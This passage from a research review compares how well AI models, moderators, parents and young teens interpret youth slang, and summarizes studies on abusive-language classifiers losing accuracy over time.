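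| Group | Meaning (%) | Context (%) | Harm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 11–14 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| Parents | 68.0 | 42.0 | 35.0 |
| Professional moderators | 72.0 | 45.0 | 38.0 |
| Claude, the best model | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| Llama 3, the weakest model | 58.3 | 42.1 | 32.5 |

The best model did about as well as the professional moderators, so replacing it with similar moderators would not have solved the problem. The comparison with the young participants is less fair because their generation's interpretations were the standard for judging the models. The participants also saw screenshots and imagined conversations, while the models received only the expression and a request to explain it or list possible harms.

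That matters because the right label for many of the expressions depends on context. "Let him cook" can be sincere praise for a skilled player or a way of mocking someone who is about to lose. A moderation system would normally receive at least the whole message, and often the replies, so the 42.3% doesn't mean that it would miss 58% of harassment. It might do better with the conversation available, or worse if it had to decide quickly and without a prompt that mentions safety.

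Who labels the messages also affects the result. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (2025) studies language that adults consider harmless but young people find toxic. A classifier trained on adults' labels would learn to let such language through, the opposite error to the false alarms on African American English. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, calls for repeated benchmarking on young people's language so that systems can interpret signs of a crisis correctly.

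None of these studies had a leading 2026 model decide whether real messages with new slang broke a platform's rules. Researchers could test this on recent conversations labelled by members of the group that uses the slang, then replace each slang term with a plain paraphrase and count how often the model's decision changed. Sun and colleagues have already written paraphrases and definitions for 836 film sentences, so the method is practical, though new slang would need new paraphrases.

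### How quickly text classifiers go out of date

Classifiers for abusive language can lose accuracy within months. *No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) cites an experiment by Florio and colleagues, who trained two classifiers on 4,000 Italian tweets from 2015 to 2017. They then tested both on tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, the F1 score of a BERT model fell by 22.7 points and that of an older kind of classifier by 28.4. These drops may not be typical, because the targets of abuse in a single country can change suddenly with the news.

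Researchers tend to divide a dataset at random, which hides this loss because the training and test examples come from the same months. Justen and colleagues compared random division with division by date, using 256,173 reader comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020. The newspaper's moderators had rejected about 6.6% of them. The researchers trained one classifier on comments from the first year and another on an equal number from the whole period, then tested both on comments from the last eight months.

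The comparison showed that random division overstates accuracy on future comments. Performance dropped sharply in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when most of the new words were about the pandemic, so the loss had more to do with news than with slang. The classifiers relied on counts of the 3,000 most frequent words and word pairs, so they couldn't use a word missing from that list. A modern language model can often infer the meaning of an unfamiliar word from its context, as *KoAGE* shows, and may lose accuracy more slowly.

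*Building for Tomorrow* (2022) tries to isolate the effect of time by keeping everything else in its experiments fixed, using three large collections of user-written text that span long periods. Even then, concept shift can occur alongside new words and topics, for example when a new law or a stricter editor changes which comments count as abusive. Better knowledge of slang doesn't help a model adjust to that change, so moderators have to label new examples or give the model the new rules.
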